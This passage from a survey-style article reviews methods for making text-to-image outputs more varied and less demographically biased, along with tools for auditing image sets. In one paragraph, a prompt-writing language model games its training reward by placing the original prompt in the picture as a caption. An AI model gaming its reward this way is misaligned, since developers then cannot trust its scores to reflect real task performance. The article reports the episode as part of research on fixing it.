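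This error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if every face has the same label. It fell from 0.147 with plain prompts to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo, and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL-E 2, a closed model. On a version of Stable Diffusion, the share of people in high-status jobs who had dark skin rose from under 2 per cent to 30 per cent. GPT-4o's work added 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per prompt.

Adding demographic words without checking the outcome can make the results less accurate. Nizam and Davis ran two older methods on the same version of Stable Diffusion: EntiGen, which adds fixed wording to the prompt, and ITI-GEN, which learns additions to the prompt from reference photographs. The average error was 0.129 with plain prompts, but 0.378 with EntiGen and 0.335 with ITI-GEN, because both methods produced mostly dark-skinned people. In EntiGen's images of low-status jobs, 93 per cent of the people were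 dark-skinned.

The researchers attribute this to reporting bias. Captions often mention dark skin and rarely mention light skin, so the model responds strongly to the first description and weakly to the second. Allocating pictures to each group fixes how many times each prompt runs, but a model can still fail to follow the prompt, as Qwen-Image did when it drew a man for "a woman mover". The researchers' claim that allocation ensures the set meets its target whatever the model's tendencies therefore seems too strong. The study also didn't check whether the group words changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings.

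### Prompts from a language model

A language model can suggest labels that the user wouldn't have thought to list. In the tool that Khanuja and colleagues built, the user looks at a few default pictures and types what should vary, such as "dog breeds". A language model writes several prompts that differ in that respect, and the image model draws one picture from each. (Varif.ai, from Michelessa and colleagues, also works by changing prompts, which it samples from shares that the user sets.)

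Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model by scoring the pictures its prompts produced. When they rewarded only variety in the requested attribute, the variety score nearly doubled, but the pictures stopped matching the original prompt. A penalty for mismatches fixed that, but the prompts then averaged 123 words and were full of details nobody had requested. After the researchers also penalised length, the language model began writing prompts that put the original prompt inside the picture as a caption, which raised the matching score. A fourth scoring term, based on predicted human preferences, stopped this.

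The trained version made pictures from four open models 2.3 times as varied in the requested respect, on average, and reduced the match with the original prompt by less than 2 per cent. An untrained language model achieved much of the same gain. On Qwen-Image, it raised the rescaled Vendi Score from 0.12 to 0.27, while the trained one raised it to 0.38.

Having a language model write the prompts also raised scores on closed image models. On GPT Image 2, the score rose by 0.19 when GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts and by 0.27 when a language model trained on Qwen-Image's pictures wrote them. Someone who asks a chatbot for varied prompts could therefore get about 70 per cent of the trained model's improvement. The trained model worked on GPT Image 2 without having been trained with it, which qualifies a claim in *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) that prompt-writing models need retraining for each new image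 model.

Writing four prompts took about half a second. The main limit is the image model's ability to follow them. For example, Khanuja and colleagues couldn't reliably vary camera angles this way. In a closed product, prompt revision may also alter the varied prompts.

### Negative prompts and the share they free

A negative prompt lists what a picture should not show. In models that use guidance, the software usually uses it in place of the empty prompt, so each denoising step moves the picture away from what the negative prompt describes. This takes no extra time and seems like an easy way to weaken a default.

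Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on SDXL in *RAIGen*, a paper mainly about finding rare attributes. They generated 500 pictures each for the prompts "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a manager", and used a separate model to label the people as white, Black or East Asian. By default, 95.6 per cent of the doctors and 87.0 per cent of the managers appeared white. They then repeated the experiment with the negative prompt "white-race, caucasian, european, blonder".

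The share of white people fell substantially for both jobs, while the share of Black people rose sharply and the share of East Asian people rose only modestly. Sreelatha and colleagues compare this uneven shift to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Reducing the majority label can therefore leave a set no closer to its target. Suppose a set has 96 white doctors, two Black doctors and two East Asian doctors, and a negative prompt replaces every white doctor with a Black one. The set now has 98 Black doctors and two East Asian doctors, and its total variation distance from equal thirds has risen slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65.

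To match target shares of images for three labels, a user must control two of the shares, which determines the third. A negative prompt lowers one share, and the model's other tendencies determine how the rest is divided between the other two labels. With only two labels, lowering one share raises the other, but the user still can't choose by how much. Using a separate prompt for each label gives the user more control because the prompts specify what should replace the default.

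### Weakening the prompt early on

Methods that act during sampling leave the user's prompt unchanged. *CADS* (2023) makes the generator ignore the prompt at first and then brings it back. If $y$ is the prompt's embedding and $n$ is random noise, the model receives this mixture at time $t$, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture):

$$\hat{y} = \sqrt{\gamma(t)}\, y + s\sqrt{1-\gamma(t)}\, n$$

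Here $s$ sets the amount of noise, and $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1 as the picture forms. With the standard settings for text-to-image models, the prompt is absent for the first 10 per cent of the process and fully present from 40 per cent onwards. Different pictures can therefore start from different layouts before the prompt takes effect. The method adds almost no time.

With CADS, the picture may no longer show what the user asked for. In *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026), a prompt for a chef's display of ingredients and pastries gave photorealistic pictures with no chef, and some had no pastries either. The researchers found a usable setting on FLUX.1-dev but none on SDXL or FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, where CADS either barely changed the pictures or made them stop matching the prompt.

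Other tests give conflicting results on how serious this is. When Shi and colleagues tried CADS on FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, the average Vendi Score for four pictures rose from 1.7 to 2.6, while a CLIP score for matching the prompt fell only from 33.8 to 32.3. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the matching score for the same model fell from 33.8 to 19.0. Shi and colleagues wrote their own version of CADS because they couldn't find official code, so differences in implementation may explain the gap. Anyone using CADS would need to tune it for their model and inspect the results.

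### Pushing the pictures apart

Ordinary sampling makes each picture independently, so nothing prevents ten pictures of a car from coming out alike. Particle guidance makes the pictures in a batch at the same time and, at each step, pushes similar ones away from each other. It does little for fast models because it has only a few steps to act in. On the four-step FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, Shi and colleagues found that it raised diversity, as measured by the Vendi Score, from 1.73 to only 1.76. On the slower FLUX.1-dev, Bhat and colleagues found that it raised the score for eight pictures from 2.77 to 3.16, but generation took nearly twice as long.

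A related approach is to generate many candidates and keep a varied selection, discarding weak candidates during denoising to save time. In tests by Bhat and colleagues, choosing eight pictures from 128 candidates raised the score to 3.61, with little change in how well the pictures matched their prompts. This took almost three times as long as ordinary sampling. Selection can't add anything the model didn't draw, so if only one in 1,000 of the doctors it draws is a woman, 128 candidates will usually include none.

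### Optimising the starting noise

Since the seed is the only thing that differs between repeated runs of a prompt, another option is to look for better starting noise. Harrington and colleagues do this by gradually adjusting the noise. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw four random noises and make a picture from each.
2. Score how different the four pictures are, and how good each one is.
3. Calculate how a small change to each value in the noise would affect those scores. This requires tracing the calculation backwards through the scoring networks and the image model.
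4. Adjust the noises, make the pictures again, and repeat until the set is varied enough or the time runs out.

The prompt, the image model and the scoring networks all stay fixed, and only the noise changes. The adjustments minimise this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\lambda_q}{B}\sum_{i} r(x_i, c) - \lambda_{\text{div}}\, v + \frac{\lambda_{\text{reg}}}{B}\sum_{i} \mathrm{reg}(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is a starting noise, $x_i$ is the picture it produces, $B$ is the number of pictures and $c$ is the prompt. The three $\lambda$ weights balance quality, diversity and the realism of the noise. In the main experiments, the quality score $r$ comes from the reward model HPSv2.

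The diversity score $v$ in those experiments is $\ln\det(I + K)$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between the pictures' embeddings and $I$ is the identity matrix. For four identical pictures it is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and for four completely different pictures it is $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. The experiments also tested the average distance between pairs, but people preferred the sets made with scores that measure the set as a whole. One likely reason is that the average rises too much when a single picture differs. Three identical pictures and one different one have half the maximum average distance, but only a quarter of the possible rise in the Vendi Score.

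The last term keeps each noise at a normal length:

$$\mathrm{reg}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 - (d-1)\ln\lVert z\rVert$$

With $d$ values in the noise, this is smallest when the length is $\sqrt{d-1}$. Random noise almost always has about that length, and models can produce damaged pictures when it doesn't.

Harrington and colleagues tested the method on 553 short prompts about objects, with four pictures per prompt. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with choosing four pictures from 64 candidates:

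| Model and method | Average distance (DreamSim) | Vendi Score (maximum 4) | Predicted preference (HPSv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, ordinary sampling | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, selection from 64 | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, ordinary sampling | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, selection from 64 | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
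| FLUX.1 schnell, optimised noise | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

The perfect Vendi Score on SDXL-Turbo is less impressive than it looks, because the score is calculated from the same similarities that the method optimised. DreamSim, a fairer test, rose by 74 per cent on SDXL-Turbo and 45 per cent on FLUX.1 schnell. Predicted preference rose slightly on SDXL-Turbo and fell slightly on FLUX.1 schnell, which was more sensitive to the settings. In a separate comparison on SDXL-Turbo, people judged the optimised sets of images more varied than ordinary ones 89 per cent of the time.

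The method can be slow. One round of adjustment took 0.35 seconds on SDXL-Turbo and 1.09 seconds on FLUX.1 schnell, using a data-centre graphics processor. The results in the table came from runs of up to 150 rounds on SDXL-Turbo and 80 on FLUX.1 schnell, which would take about 52 and 87 seconds per set. Smaller gains take less time. On SDXL-Turbo, the method beat selection from 64 candidates in about two seconds, while the selection took 11 seconds.

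Most of the adjustment affected the coarse structure of the noise, so the researchers tried starting with "pink" noise, which has more coarse structure than usual. Even without optimisation, this raised FLUX.1 schnell's Vendi Score from 2.01 to 2.21, though predicted preference fell slightly.

Shi and colleagues built on the same observation by changing only the coarse structure and holding its length exactly fixed, which allows larger adjustments. When they limited both methods to four rounds on FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, theirs raised the Vendi Score from 1.73 to 2.59, while the method from Harrington and colleagues raised it to 1.81. Their method also lowered predicted preference from 0.313 to 0.294. Harrington and colleagues originally used far more than four rounds, so the comparison favours Shi and colleagues' faster method.

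### Feature self-guidance

Bhat and colleagues avoid the repeated generation by working inside the image model. As a model processes a batch, it represents each unfinished picture as a set of internal numbers, called features. In the first fifth of the denoising process, their method takes the features from an early layer and pushes them apart by reducing this quantity:

$$G = \ln \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_j)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

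Here $h_i$ holds the features of picture $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is their cosine similarity, and a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to the most similar pairs. Pushing too far would damage the pictures, so the method runs the new features through the same layer again, which brings them closer to what the model normally produces. It then blends the two versions and continues generating. It doesn't need a separate network to score the pictures.

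The next table compares the gains over ordinary sampling. The two studies used different models and set sizes, so the table can't show which method would do better on the same model.

| | Noise optimisation, FLUX.1 schnell | Feature self-guidance, FLUX.1-dev | Feature self-guidance, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures per set | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Vendi Score | 2.01 to 2.75 | 2.77 to 3.57 | 2.14 to 2.73 |
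| Average distance (DreamSim) | 0.31 to 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Predicted preference (HPSv2) | 0.30 to 0.29 | 0.30 to 0.29 | 0.31 to 0.30 |
| Computing cost | Up to 87 seconds per set | 7% more time | 14% more time |

Feature self-guidance and noise optimisation improve variety and reduce quality by similar amounts, but feature self-guidance is much faster, so it is the better choice for someone who wants a quick set from an open model. Noise optimisation is better when time matters less, because a user can keep adjusting the noise and add pictures one at a time, each different from the earlier ones, whereas feature self-guidance has to make the whole batch together.

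The gain from feature self-guidance also depends on the model. On Qwen-Image, the Vendi Score rose only from 3.50 to 3.65. Bhat and colleagues compared their method with another noise optimiser, CNO. On FLUX.1-dev, the two had close scores, 3.57 and 3.46, and almost the same running time.

### Variety in the wrong attribute

None of these sampling methods takes into account which attributes matter to the user. The formulas above give a higher score for any difference that the embedding or the features capture, so ten images of male doctors in ten different rooms may score as well as a set that also includes women.

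Khanuja and colleagues measured this gap. On Qwen-Image, CADS produced nearly as much overall variety as their own tool (0.50 versus 0.54), but less variety in the aspect the user had asked to vary (0.29 versus 0.38). Some of the variety from CADS was in things the user hadn't mentioned.

The added variety can also be useless. When Harrington and colleagues rewarded differences in colour, their method sometimes produced plain backgrounds in different colours. When they rewarded one of the perceptual distances, it sometimes blurred a picture, which increased its measured difference from the others without adding any ideas.

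Seeking out rare pictures has the same weakness. Minority Guidance steers sampling towards pictures that are unlikely under the model. When Sreelatha and colleagues tested it with SDXL on the prompt "a photo of an assistant", animals appeared in 38 per cent of the steered pictures, compared with 15 per cent of the ordinary ones. Animal assistants are rare, but someone illustrating an article about office work would probably rather see a wider range of people.

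Some sampling methods accept a target. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adjusts the prompt's embedding during denoising so that the mix of people in the images moves towards chosen proportions. *Debias Anything* (2026) connects the image model to a network that relates images to text, and uses pairs of descriptions to define the attribute to balance. Both methods leave the image model's weights unchanged, but they need access to its internal calculations, and someone still has to specify which attribute to balance.

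Such steering can also worsen an imbalance. Nizam and Davis tested Fair Diffusion, which pushes pictures towards chosen attributes during denoising. It brought pictures of high-status jobs closer to equal shares of the three skin tones, but the error for low-status jobs rose from 0.087 to 0.170, because the method pushed towards darker skin where the model already tended to produce it.

### Changing the model

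Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the generator's weights so that the plain prompt gives the desired mix. The developer chooses target shares, generates batches of pictures and labels them with a classifier. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the labelled shares closer to the targets. Afterwards, each picture takes no extra time to make, and every user gets the new mix.

This kind of fine-tuning can balance only what its classifier recognises, and errors in the labels affect the result. Nizam and Davis add that fine-tuning requires computing power and access to the training process, and may reduce picture quality or cause the model to lose other things it has learned.

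The developer also has to choose one target mix for all users, but a mix of nurses that suits a recruitment campaign won't suit an article about the current workforce.

### What users of closed products can do

An ordinary user of ChatGPT or Gemini can apply only the methods that work through prompts:

| Method | Available in a closed product? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per label | Yes | The user has to know the labels, and the model has to follow them |
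| Prompts from a language model | Yes | Some attributes, such as camera angle, respond poorly to words |
| Negative prompt | Only if the product accepts one | The user can't choose what replaces the default |
| CADS | No, needs the weights | The pictures may stop matching the prompt |
| Particle guidance or feature self-guidance | No, needs the weights | The added variety may not be in the attribute that matters |
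| Noise optimisation | No, needs the weights | The same problem, and it can take over a minute per set |
| Fine-tuning | No, needs the weights | It requires training, and everyone gets the same target |

Typing "no white people" into an ordinary prompt isn't a reliable substitute for a negative prompt, as artists in de Groote and Riccio's study found with "no glasses". But a user can imitate the selection method by making many pictures and keeping a varied few, though they have to look through all the pictures and pay for the ones they discard.

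## Tools that show users what a set of images leaves out

To find out what a set of fifty generated pictures contains, someone has to choose which attributes to check, label each picture, and present the result so that a person understands it. Most people do all three by eye. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed five people with experience of testing AI systems. The interviewees' most common method was "just looking at the images", usually about ten at a time.

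### Choosing what to check

The Visual Bias Explorer, or ViBEx, lets users check any feature they can describe. Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, explain how it works:

1. The user names two groups to compare, such as "woman" and "man", and the image model makes 50 pictures of each.
2. The user looks through the pictures and enters a feature to test, such as grey hair.
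3. CLIP scores how well each picture matches a description of that feature, which takes a second or two for all 100.
4. ViBEx averages the scores for each group and colours the feature according to which group matches it better.

If $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$ are the two averages, the colour depends on this number:

$$P = \frac{\bar{s}_1}{\bar{s}_1 + \bar{s}_2}$$

Averages of 0.62 for women and 0.58 for men give a score of 0.52, a slight lean towards women. ViBEx treats this score as a probability, but it isn't the share of pictures with the feature. A few strong matches could produce the same score as a small difference across all the pictures, so the user still has to look at the pictures.

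Users can also reverse the test by generating five pictures of "a person with gray hair" and checking whether they look more like the men or the women. With Stable Diffusion 3, all five looked more like the men.

Four experts in AI and ethics used ViBEx on Stable Diffusion 3 and listed 24 possible biases. Eschner and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures for each of the 20 biases that concerned gender. The new pictures confirmed all four biases that the experts had found with reversed tests, including links between "happy" and men and between "beautiful" and women. They did not confirm most of the other links to women, because they mainly showed men.

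The experts could still be right. Suppose a model draws nine men for every woman, and 40 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men have some feature. In 100 pictures, 18 men and four women will have the feature, even though it is twice as common among the women.

RAIGen, the system from Sreelatha and colleagues, searches for rare attributes that nobody has named. It generates thousands of pictures from one prompt and records the image model's internal numbers for each. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might be active mainly when the doctor is a woman. RAIGen then scores each feature $i$:

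$$s_i = d_i\,(1 - \nu_i)$$

Here $\nu_i$ is how often the feature is active, and $d_i$ is how far the pictures that activate it lie from the average picture in CLIP's embedding space, both rescaled to the range 0 to 1. A distinctive feature ($d_i = 0.8$) scores 0.76 if its frequency is 0.05 and 0.32 if its frequency is 0.6. A rare feature that makes little visible difference ($d_i = 0.1$) scores only about 0.1, so the score filters out noise. A language model that can read images then names the highest-scoring features based on the pictures that activate them most.

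For "doctor", these included a female doctor, a doctor in a framed portrait and a medical chart in the background. To check that such attributes were rare, the researchers asked 25 people to count them in sets of ten pictures. The top six attributes for each job appeared on average in 1.2 of the ten pictures for doctors, 0.7 for chief executives and 2.6 for sheriffs. Someone still has to decide which missing attributes matter.

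RAIGen showed that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew few female or Black doctors and that version 2.1 partly corrected this. It also revealed changes that a check of gender and race would miss. In SDXL, outdoor settings and vintage clothing almost disappeared, and most doctors appeared in a clinical office. But RAIGen needs the model's weights and a new autoencoder for every prompt, so it suits developers better than ordinary users.

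Huang and colleagues' tool, Vipera, uses a language model to suggest attributes to check. It picks two pictures and proposes something that differs between them, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope. In a trial with 24 people, mostly students, participants checked more attributes when they had these suggestions. One realised only with this help that every picture showed a front view.

However, participants bookmarked an average of 1.2 findings per prompt with the simplest version of the tool but only 0.8 with the full version. Everyone started with the simplest version, so they may have had less left to find by the end, but checking more attributes doesn't guarantee more findings.

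### Comparing sets side by side

People often notice a pattern only when they have something to compare it with. *MIRAGE* (Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed five people one model's pictures for a prompt, then added pictures from three other models. One participant asked for "an intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and at first noticed only that everyone was outdoors. After seeing all four models' pictures, the participant noticed that darker-skinned interns wore construction clothes, while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks.

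Three of the five people said they examined individual pictures when they saw output from one model, but looked at the overall distribution when they saw output from four. They also saw more pictures with four models, and no group saw the same number from a single model, so the study can't show whether comparing models helped or whether people just needed a larger set.

WeAudit shows the images from two prompts side by side. In a trial reported in *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 university students wrote 164 reports of possible harms, and 74 per cent of the reports involved a comparison between prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they saw that the pictures of "Indian people" were of much better quality. The trial didn't include a version of the tool without the comparison view, so it is unclear how many of these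 problems the students would have found anyway.

The researchers also asked 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80 per cent of the checkers understood why the reporter considered the pictures harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the problem but most checkers didn't. The researchers suspect those reporters came from groups with few members among the checkers. A company that acted only on complaints most people understood could therefore overlook the groups its pictures already serve badly.

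### One face from a thousand pictures

Once a tool has labelled the pictures, it can show the counts in a table or chart. Vipera uses bar charts, and pointing at a bar highlights the pictures counted in it, so a user can check the labels against the images.

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) tried to make bias visible without numbers. They used SDXL to generate more than 1,000 pictures for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". Software discarded faces turned to the side, then rotated and scaled the rest so the eyes lined up. It blended the remaining pictures for each prompt into one face by taking the median colour at each point.

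The researchers then showed 291 US adults either the 40 faces or a table with the percentages of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. People spent an average of 56.3 seconds on the faces and 82.7 seconds on the table. Both groups recognised the main patterns, such as darker skin for criminals and lighter skin for white-collar workers, and their answers about comprehension and concern didn't differ significantly.

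The faces therefore seem to convey the main patterns faster than a table of 120 numbers. The experiment didn't test a bar chart, which might have been just as quick. People rated the table slightly higher for clarity (4.11 against 3.87 out of 5), but the difference didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

Republicans who saw the faces were more concerned about the patterns than those who saw the table, averaging 3.90 compared with 3.02. The researchers suggest that portraits may affect people whom statistics don't. But they ran 114 tests for differences of this kind and found two significant at the 1 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about one, so the result needs to be confirmed in another study.

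A blended face is also poorly suited to showing what is missing, because the median mostly reflects the majority. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | Women among the pictures (%) | Gender of the blended face |
|---|---|---|
| a drug dealer | 1.8 | Man |
| a trust-funder | 39.4 | Man |
| a welfare recipient | 56.1 | Man |
| a volunteer | 57.9 | Man |
| an orphan | 85.6 | Woman |

The blended faces for drug dealers and trust-funders were both labelled male, although women were 20 times as common among the trust-funders. The blended faces for welfare recipients and volunteers were also labelled male, even though most of the individual pictures showed women. CLIP labelled the individual pictures and a different program labelled the blended faces, which may explain part of the mismatch. A blended face can show a default, but someone who wants to know whether a group is rare or absent needs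 counts from the individual pictures.

### How CLIP assigns a label

Counts are only as good as the labels behind them. To label a picture, the software compares its CLIP embedding with that of a description of each possible label and picks the closest:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \cos(z, t_a)$$

Here $z$ is the picture's embedding and $t_a$ is the embedding of the text for label $a$. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) describes the usual version for gender, which compares each picture with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". This method always assigns one of the two labels, even to a picture with nobody in it, so some tools first discard pictures that match "object" better than "person" or that CLIP labels with low confidence.

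The embedding summarises the whole picture, so the software can mislabel a picture when the user cares about only one part of it. Suppose someone wants to count green and brown frogs, and one picture shows a brown frog on bright green grass. The grass makes the picture more similar to any text containing "green", because the calculation doesn't tie the colour to the animal. If "a green frog" scores 0.31 and "a brown frog" scores 0.29, the software records the brown frog as green.

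Tests on real photographs show the same kind of error. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP often predicted a locomotive or bullet train when a picture contained railway tracks, even if the object was something else. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly classified 88.3 per cent of waterbirds shown on water but only 70.1 per cent of those shown on land.

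*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on pictures of animals in common and uncommon settings. Two of the newer versions were about 6 and 10 percentage points less accurate when the setting was uncommon, and removing the background hardly changed those gaps. The background therefore isn't the whole explanation, and the animals themselves may have been harder to recognise in those pictures.

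Words cause errors too. *From What to How* (2025) lists more than 220 failures, including confusion over "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and mistakes caused by text in the image. Larger versions of CLIP did better. When Eschner and colleagues tested "black person", none of the pictures showed a person with dark skin, and the best match was a dark silhouette. A user who trusted the score could have concluded that the set included Black people.

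CLIP also has demographic biases. Eschner and colleagues gave it photographs of white and Latino people, with equal numbers of men and women in each group, and "male" matched the white group slightly better. A separate test with the word "person" found no significant difference. Ding and colleagues cite stronger evidence from earlier studies, in which CLIP's associations of faces with warmth and competence varied by race, gender and age, and CLIP linked some groups with harmful words. Those studies measured associations, so they don't show how inaccurate a count of doctors made with CLIP would be.

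### How often the labels are wrong

*BiasIG* (2026) compared several models with the judgements of ten trained people on 1,000 generated pictures. All of the models below except CLIP are vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture:

| Model | Sex correct (%) | Race correct (%) | Age correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
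| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2 | 88.5 | 32.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 61.5 |
| InternVL | 100.0 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| InternVL, after further training on labelled faces | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.2 |

The vision-language models were clearly better than CLIP at labelling sex. But without further training, they got race wrong in 12 to 26 per cent of pictures, and one was worse than CLIP on age. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

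*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports much higher accuracy for CLIP, at 95.3 per cent on race and 99.9 per cent on gender, but on an easier task. The researchers used prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and treated the prompt as the right answer, so the pictures probably showed the image model's most typical version of each group. They also used only four racial categories, leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. DeepFace, the program used in Balestri's audit of Gemini and GPT Image, scored 88 per cent on race and 93 per cent on gender.

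Newer vision-language models agree well with people on visible attributes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, people and models rated how stereotyped each picture was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but only 0.51 to 0.60 for less visible categories. Individual ratings could still differ widely. People gave one picture of a golf-cart driver an average of 4.25 for racial stereotyping, while the model Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

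Even a small error rate can hide a missing group. If $p$ is a group's true share, $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on that group and $b$ is its accuracy on everyone else, the expected share in the chart is:

$$\hat{p} = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)$$

Suppose 5 per cent of the doctors are women and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for both men and women. The chart will show 9.5 per cent women on average, and half of those will be mislabelled men. If the set has no women, the chart will still show 5 per cent on average.

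*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) uses the classifier's known accuracy to correct such estimates. In this example, subtracting 0.05 from 0.095 and dividing by 0.9 recovers the true 5 per cent. The correction works only if someone has measured the accuracy on similar pictures, and it helps little with a set of ten, where a single mistake changes a share by 10 percentage points. (Michelessa and colleagues tested CLIP's accuracy for Varif.ai too.)

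Large imbalances are safer to report. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used DeepFace, which labelled 76.4 per cent of the people as men, and a reviewer agreed with its labels for 48 of 50 pictures. The paper argues that DeepFace could get this result from an even split only by mislabelling an implausibly large number of women as men. That seems right for the overall figure, but the same argument wouldn't support a claim that a small group is present.

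Users could catch errors by checking the pictures, but many don't. Vipera lets people correct labels or ask for new ones. Many participants in the trial noticed mistakes, but only about half tried to fix them, and Huang and colleagues report that many participants ended up trusting wrong results.

### Appearance and identity

Nobody can reliably read a person's gender, ethnicity or disabilities from a face. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) therefore describes its labels as estimates of "perceived" attributes rather than the identities people would report for themselves. A bar chart of a set's ethnic make-up shows the labels a classifier assigned to the images.

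Generated people don't exist, so they have no real identity for a tool to get wrong. If the worry is that viewers will see only white doctors, then a tool should measure how the doctors look to viewers. But viewers disagree with each other. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelled the same 600 pictures, and they disagreed with each other about race about as often as either disagreed with GPT-4o. A more accurate classifier can't settle these disagreements, and a tool that shows one label for each face hides them.

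A tool that relies on visible signs can reinforce stereotypes about disability. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed generated pictures and found that disabled people mostly appeared as wheelchair users who looked sad and lonely. Most checkers could recognise a wheelchair but not deafness or chronic pain. A user who steered a set towards more disabled people would probably get more wheelchairs, and the chart would show an improvement even though the stereotype had grown stronger.

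### The attribute nobody listed

A checker can count only the attributes on its list. If the list has only two genders, the chart will have no non-binary category, and a classifier without a Middle Eastern category will put Middle Eastern faces under some other label. A user who checks gender and ethnicity may get a balanced chart and never notice that every doctor in the images is slim and under forty.

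People tend to check the same few things. In the WeAudit trial, 37.1 per cent of the tags for affected groups were about race and 31.7 per cent about gender. The tool offered examples of past findings to give users ideas, and people who viewed more of them reported more problems per prompt. However, those who viewed many examples often submitted close variations on them.

Language models have similar blind spots. Eschner and colleagues compared their experts' findings with the attributes suggested by TIBET, an automatic tool that uses a language model to suggest possible biases. TIBET's suggestions covered only half of the 24 features the experts had found. It proposed broad categories such as age group and occupation, but missed "happy" and "bright colors". One likely reason is that it makes its list from the prompt, before any images are generated.

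RAIGen starts from the image model, so it can find attributes that neither a user nor a language model would expect, such as the animals in SDXL's pictures of assistants. But it can't find anything the image model never learned to represent. Sreelatha and colleagues also adapted a tool that uses a language model to look for expected but missing groups. It suggested attributes such as non-binary cashiers and Hispanic teachers, and on average its suggestions for occupations appeared in only about 2 per cent of the pictures. The two methods find different gaps, so a developer would do well to use both.

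Users can also help each other notice what is missing. WeAudit showed participants which groups other people had already examined, and 12 of the 45 said this encouraged them to try neglected topics. One looked into disability because the tool marked it as under-explored. Another said the list of examined groups made them think of topics that weren't on it.

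## Varif.ai: a tool for checking and varying a set of images

Varif.ai combines checking and steering on one web page. The user types a prompt, gets a gallery of images, names an attribute such as colour, and sees a bar chart of the share of images with each label. Dragging the bars changes the shares for the next set of images. The software changes only the prompts, so it doesn't need the image model's weights and could in principle work with closed generators.

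### What eight people wanted

Michelessa and colleagues began by interviewing eight people about how they looked for reference images. Their design experience ranged from none to 20 years as a professional artist. Each person also chose a topic, such as falling monkeys or cockroaches drinking beer in a sewer, and tried a basic tool that made ten images from a prompt.

All eight wanted a varied set to choose from, and they thought of variety in terms of attributes. Five mentioned style, five mentioned colour and three mentioned background. One man who needed pictures of a person next to a machine wanted a range of ethnicities.

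Six of the eight people called a set diverse if it covered many different labels, but they didn't always want an equal share of each. The animator who chose the sewer wanted the manhole in the centre of most images and in a corner of a few. Two people wanted to change several images at once, for example by putting the same frog in different settings. Two also valued suggestions about what to try.

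### From ten similar doctors to a mixed set

In the paper's main example, a user types "an image of a kind doctor during a consultation" and asks for ten images. SDXL Lightning makes them in about six seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and most of the doctors are old white men.

The user then adds the attribute "Ethnicity". A language model, LLaMA-2, proposes five labels: Caucasian, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern. CLIP assigns each image the label that matches it most closely, and the software counts the results. The bar chart shows about eight in ten doctors as Caucasian and the rest as Hispanic or Middle-Eastern. Pointing at a bar highlights its images, so the user can check them.

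The user adds "Native American" to the list, clicks a button that gives every label an equal share, and generates a new set of images. After reading the new chart, the user can do the same for gender and age, or go back to an earlier set.

The labels depend on the prompt. For the attribute "age", LLaMA-2 generated decades from the 30s to the 70s for doctors, but words such as "newly built" and "ancient" for bridges. But the ethnic labels seem to come from the researchers' standing instructions to LLaMA-2, which include an example list for ethnicity with the same five labels in the same order. So a user who balances the chart probably gets equal shares of categories that the researchers wrote.

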